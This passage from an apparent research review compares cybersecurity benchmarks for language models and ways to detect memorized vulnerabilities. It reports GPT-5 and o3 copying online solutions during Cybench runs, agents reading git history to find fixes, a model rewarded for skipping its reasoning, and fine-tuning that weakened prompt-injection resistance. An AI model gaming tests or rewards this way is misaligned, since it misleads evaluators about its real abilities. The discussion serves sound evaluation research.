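A fixed set of records from 2024 goes out of date. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to CTIBench, can draw new questions from NVD and ATT&CK as those databases grow. The tested version has 8,100 questions. Its two vulnerability tasks use records published between January and July 2025, excluding duplicates and records with very short descriptions. The root cause task includes only vulnerabilities with a single CWE label. This removes some ambiguity, but a record with one label may still fit another.

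The multiple-choice questions have five options instead of four, so blind guessing scores 20% on average instead of 25%. For the technique task, GPT-5 rewrote ATT&CK's descriptions as short stories about an attack so that models couldn't rely on familiar wording. In one story, an attacker stops a server's security software and adds a folder to the list of places the software doesn't check. The model must name the one technique involved, T1562 (Impair Defenses).

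In a new task, models must identify which of ATT&CK's recommended defences would help against an attack. GPT-5 scored lowest on this task, with an F1 of 32.6%, compared with 92.0% on multiple choice, 76.0% on techniques and 39.0% on attribution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later reached 60.1% on the defence task.

Alam and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning. Their follow-up experiment suggests that missing facts were a large part of the problem. When they let GPT-5 search the web, its score rose from 39% to 63% on attribution and from 32.6% to 51.9% on defences. In one question, an attacker plugs a small remote-control device into a computer. Without search, GPT-5 recommended separating parts of the network, sensible advice but not the official answer. When it could search, it found the ATT&CK page on such devices, which recommends limiting what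 hardware people can install.

AthenaBench also reports severity differently. It converts the mean error into a percentage:

score = 1 − mean error / 7.7

The 7.7 is the difference between the lowest and highest severity scores in the data. GPT-5's 85.4% means that the model was off by 1.1 points on average, so it can't be read like an exam mark. On the same scale, GPT-4's error of 1.31 on CTIBench would be 83%.

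CTIBench and AthenaBench rank models differently, partly because their scoring differs. Berriche and colleagues compared the two benchmarks' rankings of ten models and found only weak agreement on severity and attribution (correlations of 0.29 and 0.24), although each pair of tasks is meant to test the same skill. On attribution, GPT-5.4 named the right group for 74% of CTIBench's reports but only 33% of AthenaBench's.

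### What CTIConnect adds

Analysts can search the catalogues instead of working from memory. In *CTIConnect*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize CTIBench for testing models without any way to look things up. Their benchmark has 1,860 questions in nine tasks and gives models access to CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack patterns called CAPEC, and reports from 35 sources.

The team tested ten models in three ways on matching CVE descriptions to CWE types. Working from memory, the models had an average F1 of 0.10. With an ordinary search using the CVE description as the query, they averaged 0.67. In the third version, the models restated the vulnerability in the catalogue's vocabulary and used that as the query, much like what MITRE's analyst did with BubbleUPnP. This raised the average to 0.97, and even the small Llama 3 8B scored 0.91.

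The score from memory isn't comparable with CTIBench's. GPT-5 scored only 0.15 here but 71.6% on AthenaBench's version of the task, so the set-ups must differ in some important way. The two results with search are more informative, because if an old, small model gets nearly everything right once it has a good query, assigning a CWE type to a published description is mostly a matter of looking it up.

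Matching passages from threat reports to ATT&CK techniques was harder. The ten models averaged 0.54 both from memory and with ordinary search. GPT-5's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 with search, because wrongly retrieved entries can end up in the answer. It reached 0.90 when the model first divided each passage into separate actions and searched for each one. Larger models also had a much bigger advantage here than in matching catalogue entries to each other, evidently because reading skill counts for more in this task.

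### What the scores say about analysts' work

These tasks resemble real work. So many new CVE records appear every year that somebody has to decide which bugs to fix first. A model that drafts a CWE type and a CVSS string for each record could save an analyst a lot of time. Listing the techniques in a malware report can help a security team decide what to watch for. CTIBench is therefore more relevant than CyberMetric for an organisation that wants help with known bugs. However, even Sonnet's average error of 0.8 points in the CVSS score is enough to move some bugs above or below a cut-off for urgent repair.

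Critics doubt that good CTIBench scores predict how well a model would do the rest of an analyst's job. CTIBench supplies the relevant text and sets the form of the answer. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows analysts' work more closely. The model must decide which of 488 articles matter, follow links for more information and write a report on who was responsible for an attack and how it happened. A review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), concludes from this study that scores on structured tests fail to predict performance on open-ended work. The review also notes that the study came from a single organisation, and that others can't fully repeat it because some of the experts' marking criteria are unpublished.

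*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on threat hunting, which means searching through evidence for signs of an attacker. None passed. The best model met the required standard for 5 of 13 attacker tactics, and the other four didn't meet it for any. The paper contrasts this with models' strong results on security question-and-answer tests.

Other criticisms depend on who would use the model. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a paper on how police respond to cyberattacks, describes AthenaBench's defence scenarios as too technical for the first officers on the scene. This objection is fair for a police force but hardly matters to a company with its own security analysts.

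### Where each task begins

Whoever found the BubbleUPnP bug had to notice that the program read XML from the network, suspect that it would resolve external entities, and show that it did. The CVE description, written afterwards, names the product, the faulty component and the type of attack, so a model can answer CWE-611 without seeing BubbleUPnP's code. The severity task also starts from a CVE description.

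Neither task requires a model to recognize when a suspected vulnerability isn't real, because every description is of one already reported and catalogued. A tendency to label all code as vulnerable would therefore not lower a model's score.

The technique and attribution tasks begin after an investigator has studied the malware or the attack, and they may not involve a software bug. The description of Janicab, for example, mentions a valid signature and users who were deceived, but no vulnerability.

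A discovery test based on BubbleUPnP would supply the source code but no hint that the flaw involves XML. A model could pass by identifying the faulty parser and explaining that a stranger's message can make the parser read local files, even if the model could not classify the flaw as CWE-611.

Developers don't always report results for all five tasks. *MiST* (2026), a paper on a security-trained model, reports only multiple choice and root cause, as Cisco's team did for Foundation-Sec-8B. Both tasks draw heavily on the CWE catalogue, and a model can answer many of the questions by recalling facts and matching phrases.

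## What quiz gains in security-trained models show

Foundation-Sec-8B is a good case for studying how security training affects quiz scores, because Cisco's team reported its scores alongside those of Llama 3.1-8B, the model it was built on. The two models have the same size and design and differ only in about 5 billion tokens of further training on security text, so any gap between their scores comes from that training or from chance.

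### Foundation-Sec-8B and its parent

Kassianik and colleagues ran each security quiz ten times and averaged the scores. "Mapping" in this table is CTIBench's root cause task.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-to-CWE mapping | 63.0% | 72.0% | +9.0 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 62.3% | 66.2% | +3.9 |
| CyberMetric, set of 500 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
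| SecBench, English questions | 73.5% | 72.3% | −1.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 61.7% | 59.3% | −2.4 |

The mapping gain is too large to be chance. The loss on SecBench is about seven questions out of 600, so it may be noise. The loss on MMLU, a general test of school and university subjects, is probably real, because each model's score varied by only about 0.4 points. The report gives the mapping gain as 14.29%, which is the nine-point gain divided by the parent model's score of 63.0%. This relative gain can't be compared directly with gains that other reports give in percentage points.

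The improvement is also narrow. Foundation-Sec-8B scored slightly higher on mapping than Llama 3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large and scored 70.9%. The larger model was still 7 points ahead on CyberMetric and 11 ahead on SecBench. Foundation-Sec-8B therefore had room to improve on CyberMetric, but training on 5 billion tokens of security text didn't change its score.

*RedSage* later tested the same pair and found a gain of 9.6 points on mapping, but only 1.3 on multiple choice. Scores rose by 2.4 points on CyberMetric and fell by 2.9 on SecBench. Mapping is the only task on which both teams found a large gain.

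### Where the mapping gain comes from

The two tests on which the model improved draw on the same public databases as Cisco's corpus. Kassianik and colleagues also repeated high-quality material about attackers' tactics and techniques during training. The model didn't improve on CyberMetric or SecBench, which rely more on standards, books and exams.

In *RedSage*, training on the right documents raised a model's mapping score far more than training on a large volume of security text. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, rose from 63.5% to 67.6% after training on 11.7 billion tokens of security pages from the web. When it was trained instead on a curated collection less than a tenth as large, which included MITRE's catalogues, it reached 78.6%.

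The team's own quiz of 30,000 multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. Foundation-Sec-8B scored only half a point higher overall than the model it was trained from. It gained 3.8 points on questions about frameworks such as MITRE's, but lost about a point on questions about command-line programs and about a point on questions about the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers.

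Shared sources don't prove that a model memorized the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, tested this with 3,000 newer descriptions, taken from 2025 CVE records and from GitHub's security advisories of 2024 and 2025. On these, the chat version of Foundation-Sec-8B beat Llama's by 14.3 points, compared with 17.3 on CTIBench's older records. Most of the gain carried over, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. (The test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it.)

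The model probably learned how NVD assigns labels. Lantern's bug, for example, fits both CWE-120 and CWE-787. A model that has read thousands of NVD records can learn which of the two NVD's analysts tend to choose for such a bug, and it will then score higher than a model that understands the bug equally well but has to guess. This helps with labeling CVE records, but not with finding the bug in the code.

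SecGemini, Google's security model, had the highest CTIBench scores in Cisco's comparison, with 86.3% on multiple choice and 86.1% on mapping. Cisco used Google's own figures because the model was in a closed preview. SecGemini has live access to threat intelligence, so it may be able to look up a bug's official record, which includes the label, instead of working out the answer. Search made a similar task easy even for a small, old model in CTIConnect, but search can't find a record for a bug that nobody has reported.

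### What other developers trained and tested

The same pattern appears in models from several other teams. Each row compares a security-trained model with its starting model or with a general model of the same family and size. The teams used different prompts and sometimes different questions, so only comparisons within a row are very informative.

| Security-trained model | Further training | Mapping | CyberMetric |
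|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Chat training on top of Foundation-Sec-8B | 55.8% → 69.2% | 84.7% → 83.0% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 2 million worked examples, then rewards for correct answers | 53.1% → 75.3% | 85.1% → 84.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 2 to 3 billion tokens of security text, then chat training | 55.8% → 66.6% | 84.7% → 85.6% |
| RedSage-8B-Base | Security web pages and curated documents | 63.5% → 78.4% | 92.0% → 92.6% |
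| CyberPal 2.0-8B | About 400,000 security requests with answers | 63.3% → 86.0% | 88.5% → 89.9% |
| Minerva, 8B version | Rewards for correct answers on 16 threat-intelligence tasks | 48.4% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 84.2% |

Mapping rises by 11 to 23 points in every row, while CyberMetric never moves by more than 1.7.

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe the chat version of Foundation-Sec in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They kept most security material out of the chat training, partly because including it would have made the knowledge tests less informative. The model scored 3.8 points lower than Llama's chat version on SecBench and 2.2 points lower on SecEval.

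Yang and colleagues first trained the reasoning version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on about two million worked examples, more than a quarter of them about security. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for each correct final answer. At first the model learned to skip the reasoning. It wrote something like "No" in its place and was still rewarded for giving the correct answer. The team fixed this by penalizing empty or repetitive reasoning. This shows that a test that checks only the final label can't distinguish careful analysis from a learned association.

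Trend Micro's Primus models also started from Llama 3.1-8B. The figures in the table come from Cisco's tests. Weerawardhena and colleagues found exact copies of 83% of CTIBench's mapping questions in one of the Primus training sets, Primus-Reasoning. The Primus developers had disclosed that they built the set from CTIBench, so a good CTIBench score is weak evidence about any model trained on Primus-Reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Primus-Merged beat Llama's chat version by 13.4 points on the old mapping questions but by only 7.7 on the newer ones, so some of its gain may depend on familiarity with the older records.

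*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberPal, a set of four models trained at IBM. Security experts set out the steps that a good answer to each kind of request should follow. Another language model then rewrote the training answers to follow those steps, with help from web searches. Mapping scores rose by 15.5 to 31.2 points, and the best model reached 87.4%, slightly above SecGemini.

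That ranking is uncertain because the same general model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 80.0% in IBM's tests and 71.2% in Cisco's. CyberPal's mapping scores also move in steps of 0.05 points. A single run of 1,000 right-or-wrong questions would give steps of 0.1 points, so the team must have combined more than one set of questions or more than one run.

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times, and a program compares its answers with the official label. If no attempt is fully correct, the model receives the answer and writes a short justification for it. Justifications that pass a filter become training examples, each paired with the original question, with the answer removed.

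To guard against contamination, the team trained on CVE records from before 2025, tested mapping mostly on records from 2025, and left multiple-choice questions out of the training. The Llama 3.1-8B version gained an average of 24.6 points on the four tests that matched its training tasks and 5.1 on the other eight.

The two versions that started from Qwen base models gained more on the unmatched tests than on the matched ones. Part of this gain probably came from learning to follow answer formats, which base models often fail to do. One of the Qwen versions went from 1.2% to 28% on a test of finding names in threat reports. The Llama version started from a model that could already follow instructions, so its gains better show what the security training added.

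### How much the gain depends on the tester

Three teams have compared the chat versions of Foundation-Sec-8B and Llama 3.1-8B on CTIBench's mapping task. Foundation-Sec scored between 69.2% and 70.4% in all three comparisons, but Llama scored 58.3% in the *RedSage* tests, 55.8% in those of Weerawardhena and colleagues and 53.1% in those of Yang and colleagues. The apparent gain therefore ranges from 11 to 17 points, depending mostly on how well each team got Llama to perform.

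DeepHat, a model built for attack work, scored 66.4% and 43.4% on mapping in Cisco's two reports. The second scoring program looked for the answer on the last line, and DeepHat often failed to put it there. A developer who tests a rival's model this way can report a large advantage without having trained a better one.

### No discovery scores among the main results

None of the six reports on Foundation-Sec's three versions, RedSage, CyberPal and Minerva includes a test of bug finding among its main results. *RedSage* mentions two sets of hands-on hacking exercises but leaves them out of its comparison because they are interactive. CyberPal's "real-world" tests also start from text. In one, the model matches a threat report to an attack technique, and in another it adjusts a published severity score for a particular product.

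Kassianik and colleagues list trial uses such as summarizing security alerts, drafting reports and extracting attack techniques from text, and they would reply that they weren't trying to build a bug finder. After extra training on extraction, Foundation-Sec-8B beat a similar version of Llama by more than 10% in Cisco's internal tests. Mapping is a reasonable thing to measure for these uses, but a buyer who takes "state of the art in cybersecurity" to include finding bugs would be misled.

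### Why a high correlation can mislead

Among general models, those with better quiz scores may well tend to find more bugs. A larger model has usually learned more facts, and it also tends to understand code better and keep track of longer chains of reasoning, so its size improves both its quiz score and its bug finding.

Further training can break that link. In this invented example, a company gives five models a quiz and a codebase with 50 bugs:

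| Model | Quiz score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 4 |
| Medium | 70% | 12 |
| Large | 80% | 26 |
| Very large | 90% | 38 |
| Small, after security training | 75% | 4 |

Among the four general models, the correlation between quiz score and number of bugs found is above 0.99. A straight line fitted to their results predicts 20 bugs for a model that scores 75% on the quiz. The security-trained model scores 75% but finds four bugs, the same number as before its security training.

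Adding this model to the calculation lowers the correlation only to 0.87. Someone who saw that figure could easily conclude that the quiz is a good guide to bug finding, even though the one model whose quiz score had been deliberately raised did not get better at finding bugs. To learn how the training affected bug finding, the company has to compare the small model's discovery test results from before and after the training.

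Some quiz rankings are unlikely to match how well the models find bugs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning scored 75.3% on mapping, which involves choosing CWE labels, and GPT-5 scored 72.8%, though GPT-5 led by 12.8 points on multiple choice and by 9.8 on CyberMetric. Few people would expect a slight lead in choosing labels to mean that an 8-billion-parameter model can search a large codebase better than GPT-5.

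An old test by the security company Forescout offers some evidence that specialization doesn't make up for a weaker model. Forescout gave 50 models two short pieces of code and asked them to identify the vulnerability in each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*. About 48% of the models failed the first task and 55% failed the second. On two other tasks, which required a working exploit, 66% and 93% failed.

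General commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini did best, followed by models that criminals had adapted for hacking. All 16 open models from Hugging Face did poorly. These failure rates are weak evidence about current models, and the criminals' models also suffered from unstable behaviour and limited access. The test did not include quiz scores, and its short snippets left little to search. Still, the models specialized for attacks did worse than the general ones.

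### Quiz and code scores for the same models

Of the reports on security-trained models, *Minerva* comes closest to giving both quiz and bug-finding scores. Alam and colleagues ran their models on CanaryExploit, a set of exercises in exploiting flaws in small programs. CanaryExploit measures exploitation rather than discovery, but it does require the models to work with code.

| Model | Mapping | CyberMetric | CanaryExploit |
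|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.4% | 83.2% | 10.9 |
| Primus-Merged | 56.0% | 85.9% | 29.8 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 81.3% | 0.0 |
| Llama with standard reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 85.4% | 0.0 |
| Llama with the full Minerva method | 68.8% | 84.2% | above 10.9 |

Mapping scores did not predict exploit scores in these results. Standard reinforcement learning raised Llama's mapping score by almost 18 points, while its exploit score fell to zero. The full Minerva method raised the mapping score slightly more, and the exploit score also rose. CyberMetric looks like a slightly better predictor, since Primus-Merged did best on it and also did well on exploits.

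Five small models aren't enough to establish a pattern, and the zero scores are suspicious because they could mean either that a model can't do the exercises or that it refused, answered in the wrong format or returned nothing, as Foundation-Sec once did on CyberMetric. The results still show that a model can improve greatly at naming weaknesses without getting better at handling code.

Levi and colleagues also tested whether the CyberPal models write secure code. They gave the models programming tasks based on insecure code from real projects, then used a program with 189 rules to check the models' code for the same kinds of weakness.

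| Model size | Mapping gain, in points | Secure code, general model | Secure code, CyberPal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | +31.2 | 79.5% | 71.6% |
| 8B | +22.7 | 79.6% | 70.9% |
| 14B | +15.5 | 76.0% | 69.8% |
| 20B | +18.5 | 69.4% | 65.9% |

All four CyberPal models were better than their general counterparts at naming a weakness from a description, but they were also more likely to write one into a program. The researchers call this loss in code security modest. They explain that the general models had received extra training in giving safe responses, while CyberPal started from base models that hadn't. This explanation fits the three smaller models, which started from Qwen base models, better than it fits the largest, which started from the same released model IBM compared it with and still lost 3.5 points.

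A model that writes insecure code could still be good at finding bugs in someone else's. But if security training had made these models generally better at noticing weaknesses in code, the code they wrote should have been more secure.

### What quizzes are still good for

Finding bugs probably requires some knowledge, and security training may supply facts that a general model lacks, especially about uncommon products and protocols. A developer could reasonably hope these facts will help the model choose where to look. The developer can use a quiz to check whether the model has learned them, then a bug-finding test to check whether it uses them.

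Quizzes are also useful for detecting knowledge and skills a model has lost. In tests by Weerawardhena and colleagues, the chat version of Foundation-Sec-8B scored 60.2% on MMLU, compared with 67.9% for Llama's chat version. It also scored 2.1 points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. A loss in coding skill should matter more to a buyer who wants a bug finder than a small gain in threat intelligence.

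A model can train on security text without forgetting much of its general knowledge. The RedSage developers mixed general educational text into their security web pages, equal to 30% of the security material. Their base model scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU than its parent, while Foundation-Sec-8B scored 2.7 points lower than its own parent in the same team's tests. The parents differ, so this isn't a clean test of the mixing, but comparing a model with its parent on MMLU is an easy way for a developer to check for damage.

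A quiz doesn't detect damage to skills it doesn't cover. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a study that trained Llama 3.1-8B on almost 55,000 artificial security requests and responses. The model's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. This matters for a bug finder because it reads other people's files, and a good CyberMetric score wouldn't reveal the problem.

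Security training can improve a model's practical work when it includes that kind of work. Mayoral-Vilches describes PrivEsc-LLM, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to gain administrator rights on Linux test systems. It learned first from 1,000 recorded solutions and then from rewards for success. On 12 scenarios it had not trained on, it succeeded 95.8% of the time, within 1.7 points of Claude Opus 4.6. Another project, Cyber-Zero, trained models on simulated attempts at hacking exercises and raised their scores on three sets of these exercises by 13.1 points.

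Mayoral-Vilches has an interest in this argument because Alias Robotics, the company behind the paper, supplies recordings of security work to partners and selected customers. Neither project tested whether a model could find unknown bugs in source code. But both trained their models to act on a system and then measured whether the actions worked, which is much better evidence of practical skill than a higher score for naming CWE types.

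## How to check whether a model is remembering known vulnerabilities

A test on real code can still measure memory, because nearly all the bugs available to benchmark designers are n-days, which are already publicly known. A model that remembers a bug gets the same score as one that finds it by analyzing the code, but memory doesn't help with bugs that nobody has written about.

### What can leak

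Four things about a known bug can end up in training data, and each gives away a different amount.

| What leaks | What it would be for Lantern | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | A benchmark file that marks the `memcpy` line as the answer | Everything the test scores |
| The CVE record | The description of an image caption copied without a length check | The type of bug and the feature that contains it |
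| The vulnerable code | The function `show_caption` before the fix | Nothing about the bug, though familiar code may be easier to search |
| The fix | A new line that refuses captions over 64 bytes | The exact place and the mistake |

Models train on a great deal of open-source code, so the vulnerable code is often in their training data. This is the least serious kind of leak, because a model that has read Lantern's source many times may never have read that it contains a bug. The fix reveals far more because it shows the old code next to the new, often with a message that explains the change. A model that remembers the fix can give the right answer without understanding buffer overflows.

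Some test items reveal the answer even to a model that has never seen them. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) gives the example of the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial test cases. Its file names begin with labels such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection", so a model can name the weakness without reading the code.

### Leaks during the test

A model with web access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. NIST reviewed records of models attempting the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, where the model must recover a secret string. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up of the exercise and submitted the string it contained.

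The answer may also be on the test machine. Most programmers store their code in git, a system that keeps every past version of a project. If a benchmark designer rolls Lantern back to the version with the bug but leaves the full history in place, the model can look up the later change that fixed the bug. According to NIST, agents have done this on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing ordinary software bugs.

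These leaks are easier to deal with than leaks in training. The tester can delete the project's history, block the internet and keep a transcript of every command. NIST had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for signs of cheating.

*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in Android apps, includes an audit of this kind. Five agents triggered a vulnerability in 124 runs, and the researchers had transcripts for 114. In four of those 114, the agent had looked up a published advisory. All four runs were on the same app, whose vulnerability became public in 2023. The researchers note that such an audit can't detect what a model learned in training.

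### Which date counts

Many testers use only bugs whose CVE records were published after the model's knowledge cutoff. This doesn't always rule out memorization, because a fix can be public before the CVE record is. Suppose that Lantern's maintainers publish a fix on 10 March, but the CVE record doesn't appear until 20 June. If a model's training data ends in May, it could include the fix but not the record.

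Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, found that several research teams had selected vulnerabilities by CVE date. They object that this assumes nobody published research or an exploit before the CVE record, which is often untrue of bugs that attackers were already using. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of known Linux bugs, divided them by the date developers submitted the fix. The fix date is a better choice, although an earlier bug report could still have leaked.

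A model's training data may contain almost as little about a bug from just before the cutoff as about one from just after. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) tested models on facts that had changed over time and found that most did worse on facts from after their cutoff. Some got worse even before it, probably because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so much of what is written about the last few months before the cutoff comes too late to be in the training data.

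Some developers give only a month for the cutoff, and some give no date. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) excluded any CVE published in the cutoff month when the developer gave only the month. This rule is sensible, but it left just three different CVEs from after the cutoff, too few to support a comparison.

A stricter approach is to use only bugs whose fix appeared after the model's release. This works only if the developer hasn't updated the model since, so the tester should record the exact version. The approach also leaves few usable bugs in older benchmarks. *CheckerBench* (2026) has 300 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, and only three have a CVE record from after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Benchmarks that rely on recent bugs, such as N-Day-Bench, need a steady supply of new ones.

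### Learning from old bugs is not memorization

A model trained on text about thousands of buffer overflows may detect that Lantern copies a length from a file without checking it. If so, it is applying what it learned from old bugs rather than recalling this one. This isn't cheating, since human experts learn in much the same way.

It helps to ask whether the model would still have found the bug if nobody had published anything about it. A model that remembers Lantern's fix might not have, but one that has learned only that unchecked lengths are dangerous would have. A model that remembers the caption bug and then finds a similar mistake in the code that displays copyright notices has also made a real discovery, even though the first bug suggested where to look.

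Copied code is a borderline case. Programmers often reuse code from other projects, so a model may recognize Lantern's caption function inside a different image viewer. Reporting the bug would help that viewer's maintainers, but finding it shows only that the model can recognize code it has seen before.

### Asking for the CVE identifier

One simple check is to give the model a description of a vulnerability and ask for its CVE identifier. Each recent year has tens of thousands of identifiers, so a model is very unlikely to guess the right one. A correct answer is good evidence that the CVE record, or something that mentions it, was in the training data.

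In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real advisories, chosen at random from GitHub's database, and asked for the CVE identifier of each. ChatGPT got 94 right in these tests, which ran between April and June 2024. This result may not show memorization, because the sample advisory in the paper begins with the line "cve_id: CVE-2016-3722", and the researchers don't mention removing that line before giving the advisories to ChatGPT. If they left it in, the model only had to copy the answer.

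The other results make copying the more likely explanation. When ChatGPT was given only the identifier and asked to write the advisory, 95 of its 100 descriptions were totally different from the real ones, and none were similar. It wrote believable advisories for 96 of the real identifiers, but also for 97 of 100 fake ones. This doesn't prove copying, because a model can remember a link in one direction and not the other. But if ChatGPT knew 94 of these records well enough to give their exact identifiers, it should have got more than a handful of the descriptions roughly right.

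Much newer models have also scored far lower. In *CheckerBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 could name the exact CVE for 10 of 100 sampled tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could for 8. The models worked from different material, so this is only a loose comparison.

Anyone repeating the check should remove the identifier, including from any links, and add some records published after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorized those, so if it names them correctly, the prompt must reveal the answer.

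A wrong answer is much weaker evidence than a right one, because the model may have forgotten the vulnerability's number but still remember the fix. Even a right answer doesn't show that the model used its memory to find the bug, since it might have found the bug anyway.

The model's written reasoning sometimes provides more direct evidence, and one test, VERA, audits this reasoning. *RUSTMIZAN* (2026), a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities in Rust code, includes a clear example. While examining code from a library called smallvec, Gemini 3.1 Pro named CVE-2018-20991, the affected version and the lines it suspected, although the prompt contained nothing from the vulnerability's advisory. The researchers had searched only a small part of the transcripts, so this one case doesn't show how common the behaviour is, and a model can also use a memory without mentioning it.

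### Comparing bugs from before and after the cutoff

A model that relies on memory should do better on bugs that became public before its training cutoff than on later ones. But a gap can have other causes, including chance.

Suppose that a tester gives a model 60 older bugs and 60 newer ones. The model finds 30 of the older bugs, or 50%, and 18 of the newer ones, or 30%. The gap is 20 points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of bugs, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about:

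1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For these results, it is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.3 × 0.7/60) = 0.17

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. It is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The newer bugs may also be harder to find, because the easy bugs in a popular program tend to be found early. The tester can estimate this effect by running a second model whose cutoff falls after both groups. That model could have read about all 120 bugs, so any gap in its results between the two groups should come mainly from a difference in difficulty.

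| Model | Older bugs found | Newer bugs found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested, with a cutoff between the groups | 30 of 60 (50%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 20 points |
| Comparison model, with a cutoff after both groups | 36 of 60 (60%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 15 points |

Subtracting the comparison model's gap leaves 5 points that memorization might explain. This figure combines the uncertainty of both gaps, so its margin of error is about 25 points if the two models' results are independent. The range is then −20 to 30 points, so the tester can't tell whether memorization helped. Both models were tested on the same bugs, so calculating the range from paired results for each bug would usually make it narrower. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many bugs.

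The comparison model may itself remember the older bugs better, because people have had more time to write about them. Subtracting its gap would then remove too much. A model whose cutoff comes before both groups avoids this problem, but it may be too weak to find many bugs in either.

For someone choosing a bug finder, a model's detection rate on newer bugs is more useful than the gap between its rates on older and newer bugs. A model that finds 30% of bugs it can't have read about is useful even if it has memorized every older one.

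### What before-and-after comparisons have found

Alam and colleagues made several such comparisons with CTIBench. On the root cause task, which maps CVE descriptions to CWE types, they tested models on records from 2021 and on the benchmark's usual 2024 records. All the models had cutoffs before 2024, so memorization should have helped with the 2021 records. Four of the five models did slightly worse on them. This is evidence against a large memorization effect, although the older descriptions may have been harder to label.

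The results for the technique and attribution tasks were mixed:

| Model | Techniques (F1), before cutoff | Techniques (F1), after | Attribution, before cutoff | Attribution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 35% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.49 | 0.43 | 58% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 25% | 29% |

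Alam and colleagues conclude that memorization helps to some extent with attribution, which is plausible, but the task has only 50 reports. GPT-4's percentages imply that it named the right group in 18 of 31 older reports and 8 of 19 newer ones, a 16-point gap with a 95% range from about −12 to 44. Two of the five models were right more often on the newer reports.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) is a benchmark of about 30,600 Java methods (short, named blocks of code) in which models must identify the vulnerable ones. For each model, Szolnoki and Antal labelled a method "risky" if its CVE record came out before the model's cutoff and "clean" if it came out later. They then compared the model's F1 score on 200 methods with its score on only the clean ones.

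| Model | All methods | Clean methods only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models did better on the clean methods, but in their own figures DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse. They suggest that the risky methods contain harder bugs. The differences could also be noise. Only about an eighth of the full test set is risky for GPT-4o, so its two scores mostly measure the same methods. F1 also depends on what share of the methods are vulnerable, and this may differ between the two sets. Since the audit uses CVE dates, some "clean" methods may have had a public fix before the cutoff.

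*Patch-to-PoC* compared 58 Linux bugs fixed before the cutoff with 42 fixed later and found that success at reproducing them did not depend on the cutoff. The two groups had similar shares of race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of events and are harder to reproduce. But with groups of this size and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate memorization effect.

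*PentestEval* (2025), a test of attacks on computer systems, puts vulnerabilities without a CVE record in the same group as those from after the cutoff. This makes its groups harder to compare, because a gap between them could reflect the kind of vulnerability instead of its age.

*CyberGym* (2025) separately examined 142 bugs that became public after GPT-4.1's cutoff. Given only the code, an agent reproduced five, or 3.5%. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the rate is low, but the result is more informative about discovery than a much higher score on bugs the model could have read about.

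### Renaming and restructuring the code

Another way to test for memorization is to change how the code looks without changing what it does. Here is Lantern's caption function with new names and two lines in a different order:

```c
void f1(const unsigned char *in) {
    int n = in[0];
    char out[64];
    memcpy(out, in + 1, n);
    f2(out, n);
}
```

A 200-byte caption still overruns the 64-byte buffer, so a model that can analyze the code should find the bug, but one that has only memorized that `show_caption` is vulnerable may miss it.

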